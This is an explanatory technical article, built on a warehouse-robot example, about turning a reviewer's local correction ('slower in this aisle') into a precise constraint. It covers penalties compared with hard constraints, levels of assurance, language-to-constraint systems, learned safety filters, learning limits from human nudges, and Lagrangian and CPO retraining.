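# Turning a reviewer's local corrections into guaranteed constraints on an agent's behavior

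## What is a local correction, and what would it mean to guarantee it?

A local correction is a request to change what an automated agent does in some situations while leaving its other behavior alone. A person makes the request after watching the agent work. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a game, or a language model that operates other software. Most such agents now get their behavior from a neural network, a large set of numerical weights adjusted by training, which has no single line of code that governs the faulty case. Engineers must instead retrain the network, check its actions as it runs, alter a few of its weights, or put a rule in the software around it. These methods differ in how much anyone can prove about the result.

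For example, a warehouse robot might carry bins between shelves and packing tables at up to 2 metres per second. A reviewer going through recordings of its shifts stops at one aisle and says "slower in this aisle", which would be enough instruction for a human driver.

### States, policies and rewards

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and reward. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. For the robot, that is its position, speed and load, and the obstacles nearby. The *action* is the command it sends to its motors. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the agent observes. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from the start of a job to its end. The *reward* is a number the designers assign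 to each step, such as minus one point for every second a delivery takes, and training adjusts the policy toward trajectories with a high total reward.

A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical model that combines these parts with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the constrained version, which has a limit on behavior as well as a reward, and in which only policies that respect the limit are candidates.

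In this model the robot's speed is part of the state. The robot can command braking, but it cannot command being slow already.

### Two demands that can collide

Call the old policy π₀ and the new one π. The *scope* S is the set of situations in which the correction should apply. The *constraint* C is a condition that the behavior must meet, whatever reward the agent would gain by breaking it. The task is then to find a π such that

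- in every state inside S that the agent reaches, its behavior under π satisfies C;
- in every state outside S, π(s) = π₀(s).

For the robot, S contains every state whose position is in the aisle, and C might be "speed at most 0.5 metres per second", though translating "slower" into 0.5 is a separate problem. The second requirement is called *preservation*.

Taken literally, the two demands often cannot both be met. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a short argument for this. A policy that may differ from the old one only on S follows the old one until the run first reaches S. So the robot arrives at the aisle at 2 metres per second, as before, and breaks the limit in its first state inside. The *losing set* is the set of states from which no action can avert a violation. For a robot at full speed, it extends from the aisle back along the corridor by the robot's braking distance.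 *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that forbidding failure one step at a time is not enough, because the agent may already be in a state that leads to failure under every controller.

One way to resolve this conflict is to let the policy change on the approach as well, so that the limit holds in the aisle and the original behavior need not be preserved there or in the last few metres before it. Data on how people correct robots support this. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compares two learned triggers for switching a correction on. The first, trained on states in which a person was already steering, fired in none of ten runs where the robot worked alone, while the second, trained on the states just before the person stepped in, fired in all ten. But the second trigger did not reliably fire on time. When the task was to insert a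 marker, it caught only 17 of 36 held-out moments at which people had begun to correct.

Another option is to rank the demands, so that the constraint must always hold and the old behavior is preserved as far as possible. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) does this by pairing the policy with a backup controller that overrides unsafe actions. The method then searches for the policy whose actions differ least from the old policy's among those that never trigger the backup. The test case resembles the aisle example. An underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and the new requirement caps its speed at the hilltop. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average and always arrived too fast. Retraining it on the backup's interventions raised the average to 89.3 steps. The least-deviation repair took 84.9 and kept to the limit in every run. Although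 the cap applied only at the hilltop, the car had to slow down on the slope below to meet it.

*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) reverses the priorities. Every starting point that worked before must still work, and the repair should then fix as many failing ones as it can. The motivating example is a care robot that reaches a patient's bed in time from everywhere except the kitchen. This problem always has a solution, since the old policy already meets the requirement, but the solution may repair very little. The paper's algorithm fixed 81.4% of the failing regions for a simulated underwater vehicle and 23.5% for a version of the car in the valley. The requirement is also weaker than π = π₀, because the care robot may take a completely new route to the bed as long as it arrives in time. A warehouse manager would probably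 accept that, at the risk of unexpected behavior that a success check does not measure.

Preservation matters inside the scope too, because a robot that stops in the aisle obeys the speed limit but no longer does its job. *CS-Pi* (2026), on robot manipulation, therefore seeks actions that satisfy the constraint and remain likely under the existing policy. Its target is the old policy's probability distribution over actions, with the forbidden actions removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The same tension arises in *VEPA* (2026), which repairs a set of explicit rules that guard a language-model agent. Its search keeps an archive of candidate rule sets because the set that repairs the most failures may also cause the most *regressions*, which are cases the agent handled correctly before the fix but fails afterward.

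### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Taking points off for speeding in the aisle, while leaving the rest of the learning problem unchanged, does not guarantee that the robot will slow down. Suppose the aisle is 20 metres long and the robot loses one point per second. At 2 metres per second, it crosses in 10 seconds and loses 10 points. At 0.5 metres per second, it crosses in 40 seconds and loses 40. If it also loses 2 points for each second above the speed limit, the fast crossing loses 10 + 20 = 30 points and the slow one still loses 40, so a well-trained robot will keep speeding.

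The robot slows down only if the speeding penalty is above 3 points per second. With a penalty of 4, the fast crossing loses 50 points and the slow one loses 40, so the robot slows down. If someone then doubles the time penalty to 2 points per second for peak season, the fast crossing loses 20 + 40 = 60 points and the slow one loses 80. The robot speeds again, although nobody changed the correction.

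Economists and engineers call that tipping point the *shadow price* of the requirement, meaning how much is given up by obeying it, in the units of the penalty. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured its effect in the heating and cooling of simulated buildings, where every room had to stay within its comfort band. With everything else equal, a penalty well above the shadow price gave the same result as a hard constraint. With a penalty well below it, the controller ignored the comfort requirement almost entirely, and the overall score was nearly 17 times as bad. The shadow price also varied from building to building. The penalty weight that did best on the 30 training scenarios did 3.9% worse than the hard constraint on 48 new buildings. A somewhat lower weight was only 7.5% worse in training but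 379% worse on the new buildings.

A very large penalty for failure can work in theory, but it can cause problems in training. Massiani and colleagues prove that in deterministic systems, under mild conditions, some finite penalty always yields a policy that is both safe and optimal for the task, and that larger penalties work too. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. According to *CSPO* (2026), large penalty weights make the learning signal noisier and can produce overly cautious behavior. For example, a robot penalized heavily for every wheel slip may learn to avoid the aisle. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that raising a drone's collision penalties made ordinary training unstable.

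A penalty can also fail because of its form. If the robot is penalized for its speed rather than for exceeding the limit, the total penalty over the crossing is the weight times 20 metres at any speed, so no weight slows it down. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the cleaner example of minimizing cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε less than 1. For every c, the weighted sum cos x + c·sin x has its minimum at an end of the interval. The end at π/2 breaks the limit, while the end at 0 keeps sin x lower than required and so makes cos x larger than necessary. The right answer, where sin x equals ε, is never the minimum. They acknowledge that penalties on the violation alone avoid this particular problem.

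Finding suitable weights is much harder when there are several requirements. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) tried seven weights for each requirement on a navigation task like those video-game designers face. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 trained policies met both and still did the task well, but with three, none of the 343 policies met all the requirements and did the task well.

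Penalties are sometimes the better choice. When Chen and colleagues re-scored their runs with comfort at a hundredth of its original weight, the penalty beat the hard constraint by 28%, because maintaining full comfort was no longer worthwhile. If the reviewer merely wants the aisle a bit calmer, a penalty on speed expresses that well. If the reviewer means a limit, Ramirez and colleagues have the stronger argument, because anyone can check "at most 0.5 metres per second" against a log, whereas someone can lower a penalty weight and describe the change as tuning.

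### Four strengths of assurance

Even true constraints can come with stronger or weaker guarantees. A *guarantee* is a statement that someone has proved under listed assumptions, so a clean test record isn't a guarantee, however long it is. The options for the aisle are below.

| Strength | Statement | What it assumes about the world and the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, under a stated model | Speed ≤ 0.5 m/s at every moment in the aisle, for every disturbance the model allows | Braking, slip and load stay within the model's bounds; position and speed readings have a known maximum error; the run starts outside the losing set |
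| On average | Expected seconds of speeding per crossing ≤ d | The crossings behind the estimate resemble future ones; the sensors count speeding correctly |
| With a chosen probability | Probability of any speeding during a crossing ≤ δ | The model has the likelihood of disturbances and sensor errors right, as well as their size |
| Only in the cases tested | No speeding in n recorded crossings | The speed log is accurate; nothing follows for other crossings |

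The every-step guarantee depends most heavily on its model. On a wet floor, the robot may brake at half the rate the proof assumed and overshoot, even though the proof is still valid. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) state in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure of the formal problem. Their review assumes that measurements of the state are available and does not address how to estimate it. In a warehouse, estimation errors may be the larger risk. If the robot is already in the aisle but places itself a metre short of it, a flawless speed check will apply the corridor's limit. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for any runtime check to have fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, an available corrective action, and a fallback for when the calculation fails, in addition to a correct calculation.

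A limit on the average can still allow serious violations. If an agent may speed for an average of one second per crossing, it can make nine perfect crossings and drive the whole of the tenth at full speed. Brunke and colleagues put such *expected-cost constraints* in the lowest of their three safety levels, together with penalties. Methods at this level are still popular, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this mainly to the fact that they need no explicit model, since the agent learns about safety from experience.

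A probabilistic guarantee depends on whether the probability applies to each second or to the whole crossing. A 99% chance of compliance in each second of a 40-second crossing gives only a 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% chance of a crossing with no violations, if the seconds are independent. The version in the table covers the whole crossing. Mestres and colleagues show that limiting an average can guarantee it, because the chance of at least one violating step never exceeds the expected number of such steps. If speeding is counted in whole seconds and the expected count per crossing is at most 0.01, then at most one crossing in a hundred contains any speeding. Meeting the probability limit does not guarantee meeting the limit on the average. If one crossing in a hundred is made entirely at full speed, which takes 10 seconds, the probability of a violation is still 1%, but the average is 0.1 speeding seconds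 per crossing, ten times the limit.

Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot and a drone with the averaged form because the direct probability constraint tended to stall learning. They report that the experiments did not meet some of their theorems' assumptions, including the number of sample runs per update. The robots' good behavior is therefore evidence from testing, and the paper's proof does not guarantee it.

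Tests can support a probability if the future resembles the past. If the true violation rate were 1%, 300 crossings in a row would be clean only about 5% of the time, so such a run makes a higher rate unlikely. That inference no longer holds if the shelving changes or the load gets heavier. Lu and colleagues explicitly combine proof with testing. They protect regions of starting states that a verifier has proved correct in full. During repair, they judge the remaining regions from a finite sample of points, because the verifier sometimes fails to prove a region that is in fact correct.

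How strong the aisle constraint needs to be depends on why the reviewer made the correction. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, and gives minor overshoot in speed as an example where a soft constraint is enough. The aisle would need a hard constraint if the reviewer was worried about people stepping out of a side door, but a soft one would do if the concern was rattling pallets.

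All four strengths also assume that the constraint is correct. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) asked people without programming experience to correct a simulated kitchen robot after a failure. They turned the answers into a *shield*, a component outside the policy that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces the bad ones. In one scenario, the robot had run out of tomato slices. A useful answer was to fetch a whole tomato and chop it, but one participant told the robot to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. The shield carried out that instruction, the robot reached for a slice that did not exist, and the correction triggered itself endlessly.

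## How is "slower in this region" turned into a precise constraint?

To enforce "slower in this aisle", an engineer needs a region with definite edges, a speed limit in metres per second and a rule for when the limit applies. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses *ambiguity* only for expressions with two or more distinct readings, and notes that robotics research often fails to separate it from vagueness. "This aisle" is at worst ambiguous, because the reviewer could mean aisle 7 or aisle 8, and one answer settles which. "Slower" is vague, because every speed below 2 metres per second is slower and the word doesn't specify 0.5 or any other limit.

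### The region and the number

In a warehouse, the region is easier to define precisely than "slower", because the robots already navigate by a map. VDA (2026), the German automotive industry association, publishes VDA 5050, an interface between mobile robots and the software that directs a fleet of them. One of its zone types is an area on the map with a maximum speed, which is exactly what the aisle correction needs. A robot counts as inside once any part of it or its load crosses the border, and it must already have slowed to the limit by then. Counting the load matters because, if the software tracked only the robot's centre, a pallet extending 0.6 metres ahead of that point would be 0.6 metres into the aisle at full speed before the limit took effect. Where two speed zones overlap, the lower limit applies.

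Nav2, an open-source navigation package, lets engineers paint speed zones onto an image of the map, where the shade of grey sets the limit as either a percentage of top speed or an absolute value. A limit of 25% means 0.5 metres per second for the robot in the example, but 0.75 for a successor with a top speed of 3, so a hardware upgrade would loosen the correction without warning. According to Nav2's *Speed Filter Parameters*, a value of zero means no restriction, so an engineer who enters 0 to keep robots from moving in the aisle removes the limit instead.

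Someone still has to choose the speed limit. *[Nav2] Speed Restriction Support Now Available* gives the example of a warehouse corner full of crystal vases, where a robot should do everything "twice as slow". Halving the speed is a natural reading and would give 1 metre per second in the aisle, but it is safer to work out the limit from the reason for the correction. Suppose the reviewer worries about people stepping out of a side door, and the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared and would have half a metre to stop. Ignoring reaction time, the stopping distance is v²/(2a), so the speed can be at most √(2 × 1 × 0.5) = 1 metre per second. At 0.5 metres per second the robot stops within 12.5 centimetres. If the reviewer is worried about rattling pallets, no such calculation helps, and someone has to drive the robot along the aisle at several speeds and listen for rattling.

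### The formula

The correction means that if the robot is in the aisle, its speed is at most v_max. This conditional is false only when the robot is in the aisle and moving faster than v_max, so it is equivalent to "the robot is outside the aisle, or its speed is at most v_max".

Let d(x) be the signed distance from the robot to the aisle in state x, which is positive outside, zero at the border and negative inside, and let v be the robot's speed. The difference v_max − v is zero or more exactly when the robot keeps to the limit. The larger of two numbers is zero or more exactly when at least one of them is, so the "or" becomes a maximum:

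max(d(x), v_max − v) ≥ 0

With v_max = 0.5, three states show how it works.

| State | d(x) | v_max − v | Maximum | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m outside the aisle, at 2 m/s | 3 | −1.5 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 m inside, at 2 m/s | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | No |
| 1 m inside, at 0.4 m/s | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |

Only the sign of the maximum is meaningful, because the formula compares metres with metres per second. If engineers require the maximum to be at least 0.25 so that the robot is already slow 25 centimetres before the aisle, they also cut the speed limit inside the aisle from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second. Subtracting the margin from the distance alone avoids this: max(d(x) − 0.25, v_max − v) ≥ 0.

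The formula also accepts some states in the losing set. A robot 1 metre outside the aisle and heading toward it at 2 metres per second satisfies the formula, but braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs (2² − 0.5²)/2 = 1.875 metres to slow to 0.5 metres per second. Whoever enforces the constraint therefore has to compute the losing set too.

### Filling in the formula from a sentence

An engineer can write one such rule by hand in a few minutes. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a system that automates this for instructions such as "move slower around the bed", where the robot must find the region itself. The system has a language module, a perception module and a safety filter.

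The language module, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives the instruction with a description of the robot and a few worked examples. It fills in a template with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. The perception module then looks for the object in the camera images. One vision model can find almost any object by name but blurs its edges, so the module combines it with a second model that draws accurate edges but cannot match them to the instruction. Depth readings place the resulting outline on a floor map, and d(x) is the distance to that outline. At every control step, the filter simulates possible motions over a short horizon, scores each by its worst moment, and changes the planned command if the predicted margin is too small.

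Feng and colleagues add a turning limit to the conditional formula, giving max(d(x), min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω)), where ω is the turning rate. The minimum means "and": the robot must keep to both limits near the object. Oddly, they list this version under vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs". Their formula for plain speed rules is only the minimum, with no distance term. Taken literally, it would slow the robot everywhere, so the aisle rule needs the version with the distance term.

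Translating instructions into constraints was the most reliable step. In 60 attempts at 12 instructions, GPT-4o produced the correct constraint 52 times and asked for clarification the other 8 times.

The team then tried six slow-down instructions in simulated buildings, with five runs each. The robot obeyed the speed rule in 93% of runs, and in 90% it also reached its goal without breaking any other constraint. With collision avoidance alone, it obeyed the speed rule in 17%. With vaguer instructions, such as the warning about the stairs, the robot never broke the constraint but finished only 60% of its runs. The conditions were favorable because the simulator supplied perfect position estimates and noise-free sensor readings. The test on a real robot used a no-go rule, which kept the robot from going under a standing desk.

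The paper states that the filter does not formally guarantee safety over time, because it looks only a limited way ahead and samples motions at random. The constraint is explicit and hard, but the assurance is only the weakest kind, that the robot behaved well in the cases tested. The paper argues that this matters little for a robot that can stop within a few steps. That seems fair for a small indoor robot but less so for one hauling a heavy load at 2 metres per second.

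### When the region comes out the wrong size

An early result shows that the wording of a correction can greatly change the region. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, used a vision-language model to draw a rectangle around whatever the person named, projected it onto the floor and made the robot stay out. In a simulated home gym, they described the same workout corner in several ways. "Floormat and weights" gave an area 0.83 times the true one. Vaguer descriptions gave larger areas, and "exercise station" gave one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room. In a hallway, where every description named a single rug or carpet, the ratio stayed close to 1. The vague wording probably enlarged the area because an "exercise station" has no visible edge for the model to detect.

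The estimated region can be too small or too large, and both errors matter. At 0.83 times the true area, it leaves at least 17% of that area unprotected. At 4.04 times, the warehouse robot would move slowly through about 80 metres of aisle instead of 20, which adds 90 seconds to every trip.

Better vision removes part of this problem. Feng and colleagues compared the rectangle method with their own outlines, using the same filter for both. In tests with no-go areas, oversized regions kept the robot from its goal in 45% of runs with rectangles and 5% with outlines. When the region is a fixed place, such as an aisle, a warehouse should take the borders from its map, which avoids most of the problem. Perception is needed when the region moves, as in "slower around the forklifts".

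Santos and colleagues also tested remarks that came late. Their system needed about 3 seconds to update the safety controller, and a robot already too close to the area couldn't turn away before entering it. A reviewer who works from recordings avoids this problem because the rule can be in place before the next shift.

### Filters that take the sentence as input

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) replaces the written formula at runtime with a single neural network. The network takes the camera images, the text of the constraint and a proposed action, and estimates whether the action will lead to a violation. If it predicts one, the filter substitutes a safer action. The filter is separate from the robot's policy because policies that accept spoken instructions may ignore safety requests unlike those in their training data.

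For a local correction, it matters whether such a filter restricts only what the person named. To test this, the researchers put two objects in front of a simulated robot arm, named one as forbidden, and steered the arm toward each in turn. In a grasping task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the harmless one in 74%. In a wiping task, the rates were 38% and 56%. A perfect filter would score 0% and 100%. This one clearly responds to the text, but it often allows contact with the forbidden object and blocks contact with the harmless one. With objects that were not in its training data, contact with the forbidden one rose to 52% in grasping and 56% in wiping.

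Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter provides no guarantees. They also leave open what it should do when the text does not match the scene. When they told it to grasp a cube in a scene with only cylinders, it mostly relied on the color they had named, which may not be what a user would want.

For the aisle, the written template is the better choice for now. The reviewer can read "aisle 7, 0.5 m/s" and catch a mistake before the rule takes effect, which isn't possible when a constraint exists only as numbers inside a network. Learned filters could be more useful for constraints that are hard to write as a distance or a speed, such as "don't leave the stack wobbly", but training them requires some way to identify violations. The team tested eleven vision-language models for this, and the most accurate one recognized only 56% of the violations, so the researchers trained their filter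 with an ordinary distance formula.

### Learning the limit from nudges

A person beside the robot may find it easier to press the brake than to name a speed. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) infer the constraint from such nudges, using only their direction and ignoring their strength. The robot uses model predictive control, so it plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The planner's constraint has unknown parameters, and each nudge rules out some of their possible values.

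Suppose the only unknown is the aisle's speed limit, which could be anything from 0 to 2 metres per second, and the robot's current guess is 1. As the robot speeds up in the aisle, the person presses the brake at 0.4. The limit must be below 1, because a limit of 1 would have given the person no reason to brake yet. It must also be above 0.4, because the method assumes that people step in before the robot exceeds the limit. The range shrinks to between 0.4 and 1, and the next guess is the midpoint, 0.7.

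The full method describes the constraint as a weighted sum of chosen functions of the planned motion, such as bumps centred on different points in space, and has to find the weights. It starts from a box that should contain the right weights. Each nudge yields two linear inequalities, which slice off part of the box:

- the nudge points toward motions that are better under the true constraint, once speed and safety are weighed together;
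- the current plan still satisfies the true constraint.

The robot then tries the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits into the remaining set, so the next cut removes a good share whatever its direction. Xie and colleagues prove that with r weights, at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume remains after each nudge. With five weights that is 80%, so 31 nudges shrink the set to less than a thousandth of its original size. From this they derive an upper limit on the number of nudges the robot needs to find an acceptable constraint.

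The proof assumes that nudges point the right way on average, that they come while the robot is still safe, and that the starting box contains the true constraint. The algorithm can often detect a failure of the last assumption, because its guesses then drift to the edge of the box. A late nudge is harder to detect. If the person's real limit is 0.5 and they brake at 0.6, the method keeps the range from 0.6 to 1 and permanently discards the right answer. This makes the method a poor fit for a reviewer who watches recordings, since they usually notice a robot when it is already going too fast.

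Fifteen people tried the method. In two simulated games, steering a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a slot, they succeeded in 89.3% of trials, with about 16 nudges per success. With a real arm that had to pour water while moving, they succeeded in 84% of trials, with about 7 nudges per success. Wrong nudges caused most of the failures in the games.

The drone game also shows that a learned constraint can be accurate only near where people gave corrections. All the targets lay above the gate, so the drone kept flying too high and people corrected it near the top edge. The learned boundary matched the top edge but not the bottom one, and the researchers expect the drone to fail if someone sets a target below the gate. Nudges given at one end of the aisle could likewise produce a speed limit that holds only there. Words are better for specifying where a rule applies, and a few well-timed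 nudges could then show how slow "slower" should be.

### What the reviewer did not say

A region and a number don't fully determine the constraint's scope. The reviewer may have meant this aisle or every aisle with a side door, today's shift or all shifts, only loaded robots or empty ones too. Each reading gives a different set S, and the recording that prompted the remark is consistent with all of them.

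The software often picks one by default. In VDA's interface, the only parameter of a speed zone is the maximum speed, so limiting a zone to one shift requires a second zone set and someone to switch between the two. A zone set is tied to a map but not to a particular version of it, so if the warehouse moves its shelving and updates the map, the slow zone can stay at its old coordinates, where there may no longer be an aisle. Some robots cannot process speed zones, and the fleet software has to check for this before anyone assumes that the rule covers every robot. Extending a rule to more places is easier. In Nav2, one painted mask can be reused for all hotel rooms of the same shape, which suits "every aisle like this" but also makes it easy to slow down aisles the reviewer never looked at.

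When a correction is ambiguous, the system can ask the reviewer what it means. *CATWAY* (2026), which studies robots that can act, ask or refuse, lists gaps that make an instruction ambiguous, including several objects that fit the description, an open scope, and a missing parameter *without a safe default*. That last condition is a useful test for when to ask. A missing speed has a fairly safe default, because the system can start low and let the reviewer raise it. The choice between one aisle and all of them has no safe default. Applying the limit to one aisle exposes people at other side doors to a robot moving at 2 metres per second, while applying it to all of them adds 30 seconds for each extra 20-metre aisle the robot crosses.

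*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) warns that too many questions overload the operator, and reports that questions aimed at the specific difficulty work better than requests to rephrase the whole task. Several systems try to ask only when necessary. *Take That for Me* (2025) describes one, CLARA, in which a language model separates clear commands from ambiguous or impossible ones and asks only about those it finds ambiguous. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has a language model write a single short question that lists the available options. For the aisle, that might be "Only aisle 7, or every aisle with a side door?"

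Most of this research concerns robots that have to stop and wait for a reply. A reviewer going through recordings is already at a desk, and no delivery is on hold, so a question takes a few seconds. The system can therefore ask more readily than it could during a job, at least when two interpretations of the correction would make the robot behave differently somewhere it drives. It can also apply the correction to aisle 7 alone right away, since every interpretation includes that aisle, and leave the other aisles unchanged until the reviewer answers.

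## Can retraining make the agent obey the constraint?

Once the reviewer has settled on "aisle 7, at most 0.5 metres per second", engineers can add the rule to the training problem and train the policy again. They usually do this with a constrained Markov decision process in which the limit on behavior takes the form of a cost. The cost adds up over a run just as the reward does, and the designers set a limit d on its expected total. Training then has to solve

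maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a run under policy π, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost. Both are averages over many runs, so this is an expected-cost constraint. Many algorithms also *discount* the future. They multiply whatever happens t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that distant steps count for less.

For the aisle, the cost is 1 for each step in which the robot is in the aisle and above the speed limit, and 0 otherwise. If a step lasts one second, J_C is the expected number of speeding seconds per crossing. Roy and colleagues recommend 0-or-1 costs because they make it easy to choose a limit on the total cost. Dividing that total by the number of steps gives the share of time spent in violation, so a designer can directly set a limit such as 1%. With other costs, engineers have sometimes had to train an unconstrained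 agent first to learn which limits were sensible.

Roy and colleagues calculate that share over every step in the training data. If the robot spends 5% of its time in the aisle, limiting speeding there to 1% of all steps lets it speed for a fifth of its time in the aisle. Counting speeding per crossing is safer for a local correction.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve the constrained problem is the *Lagrangian method*. It combines reward and cost into one score,

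L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a penalty weight that the algorithm sets itself. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and correcting λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

with a small step size η. The weight rises while the robot speeds too much and falls, at most to zero, while it speeds less than the limit allows. Nobody has to guess the shadow price. If the warehouse doubles the time penalty for peak season and keeps training, λ climbs to the new price.

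The aisle example also shows why λ tends to oscillate. With the original time penalty, the shadow price is 3 points per second of speeding. Take d = 0.5 and η = 0.1, and suppose training finds the best policy for each λ. At λ = 0 the robot speeds for all 10 seconds of a crossing, so each update adds 0.1 × (10 − 0.5) = 0.95. After four updates λ is 3.8 and the robot obeys. Now J_C is 0, and each update subtracts 0.05. Sixteen updates later λ is back at 3, the robot speeds again, and λ jumps to 3.95. From then on, only one policy in every 20 speeds, and it does so for the whole of every crossing. The average over training is exactly the permitted 0.5 seconds per crossing, but an engineer who stops at the wrong update gets a robot that always speeds.

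Real policies change gradually, so the swings are less abrupt, but the cause is the same. The multiplier keeps rising until the violations stop, and by then it is too high. It can also rise too slowly. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe zone. The Lagrangian method roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. The penalty needed to restrain it then grew faster than λ did, and violations spiked. In a simpler version of the task, starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations but greatly reduced the reward.

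For this reason, as *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, such methods do not limit violations during training, even if the final policy complies. This matters little in a simulator, but a robot learning on a warehouse floor would need a shield while it trains.

If d is set to 0 to forbid speeding altogether, λ can never fall, because J_C is never negative. A policy that chooses its actions with some randomness will always speed occasionally, so λ grows without end. Roy and colleagues describe how very large multipliers destabilize learning. They rescale the weights on the reward and all the constraints to add up to 1, which lets one constraint dominate without making the updates larger.

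### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy to stay close to the limit, including those before the final one. Each update of their algorithm, CPO, has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate how a small change in each network weight would affect J_R and J_C.
3. Among the changes with a predicted cost of at most d, pick the one with the highest predicted reward, without leaving the *trust region* around the current policy.
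4. Shorten the step if the recorded data suggest that it would break either condition.

The trust region contains all policies whose average *KL divergence* from the current one is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The region matters because the predictions are based on the states that the current policy visits, and a very different policy would visit different states.

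The cost condition in step 3 uses a straight-line forecast, c + b·(θ′ − θ) ≤ 0, where θ and θ′ are the old and new weights, c = J_C − d is the current excess over the limit, and b lists how steeply the cost changes with each weight. If the robot is 2 seconds over its limit, the change in weights must be predicted to reduce its time by at least 2 seconds.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region has a low enough predicted cost. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as fast as the region allows. Retraining after a correction usually starts this way, because the reviewer was complaining about a policy that breaks the rule. A robot that speeds for 10 seconds per crossing has to cut that to 0.5, and the recovery steps do nothing to protect its ability to deliver bins.

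Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the cost after an update that satisfies the conditions of step 3 exactly:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400, so the bound is d + 1,400ε. A robot that speeds at every step forever has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Unless ε is below about 0.07, the bound is higher than this maximum and rules nothing out. Suppose one decision can change the expected speeding by a full second, so that ε = 1. To guarantee a cost within half a second of d, δ would have to be about 1.3 billionths, nearly eight million times smaller than 0.01, and training would make almost no progress.

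The bound also assumes an exact calculation, but the working algorithm uses linear approximations and a limited sample of runs. CPO did much better in experiments than its bound guarantees. In simulated tasks with a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, it drove the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. When the four-legged robot was trained with a fixed penalty instead, a weight of 1 led to massive violations, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. Achiam and colleagues removed almost all of CPO's remaining error by adding a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

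### What a limit on the average lets through

If training succeeds and J_C is exactly 0.5, the robot may have learned to obey the limit in 19 crossings out of 20 and take the other at full speed, which gives 10 speeding steps in 20 crossings. It may instead have learned to brake half a second late every time. Both policies meet the budget and average 38.5 seconds per crossing, so neither the budget nor the reward distinguishes them, although they could pose very different risks to someone stepping out of the side door.

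Policies of the first type also arise outside this example. Roy and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not. Sometimes the optimal policy breaks the rule at random, just often enough to use up the budget.

Other constraints tell the two policies apart.

| What the constraint limits | One crossing in 20 at full speed | Half a second late in every crossing |
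|---|---|---|
| Average speeding time per crossing | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Share of crossings with any speeding | 5% | 100% |
| Speeding time that at most 1% of crossings exceed | 10 s | 0.5 s |

The middle row replaces the sum of the costs over a crossing with their maximum. With a 0-or-1 cost, the maximum is 1 if the robot speeds at all, so its average is the probability of any speeding. If the maximum is zero in every run, the robot obeys in every state it reaches, as "at most 0.5 metres per second" literally requires. If the cost is instead the excess speed in metres per second, the maximum is the worst overshoot, and a limit on it permits small errors but no large ones.

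The last row is a *value-at-risk* constraint, which concerns the rare bad runs. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that most research still limits the expected cost and ignores the tail of the cost distribution. The choice of percentage matters because at 5% instead of 1%, the policy that takes one crossing in 20 at full speed would have a value-at-risk of zero and pass.

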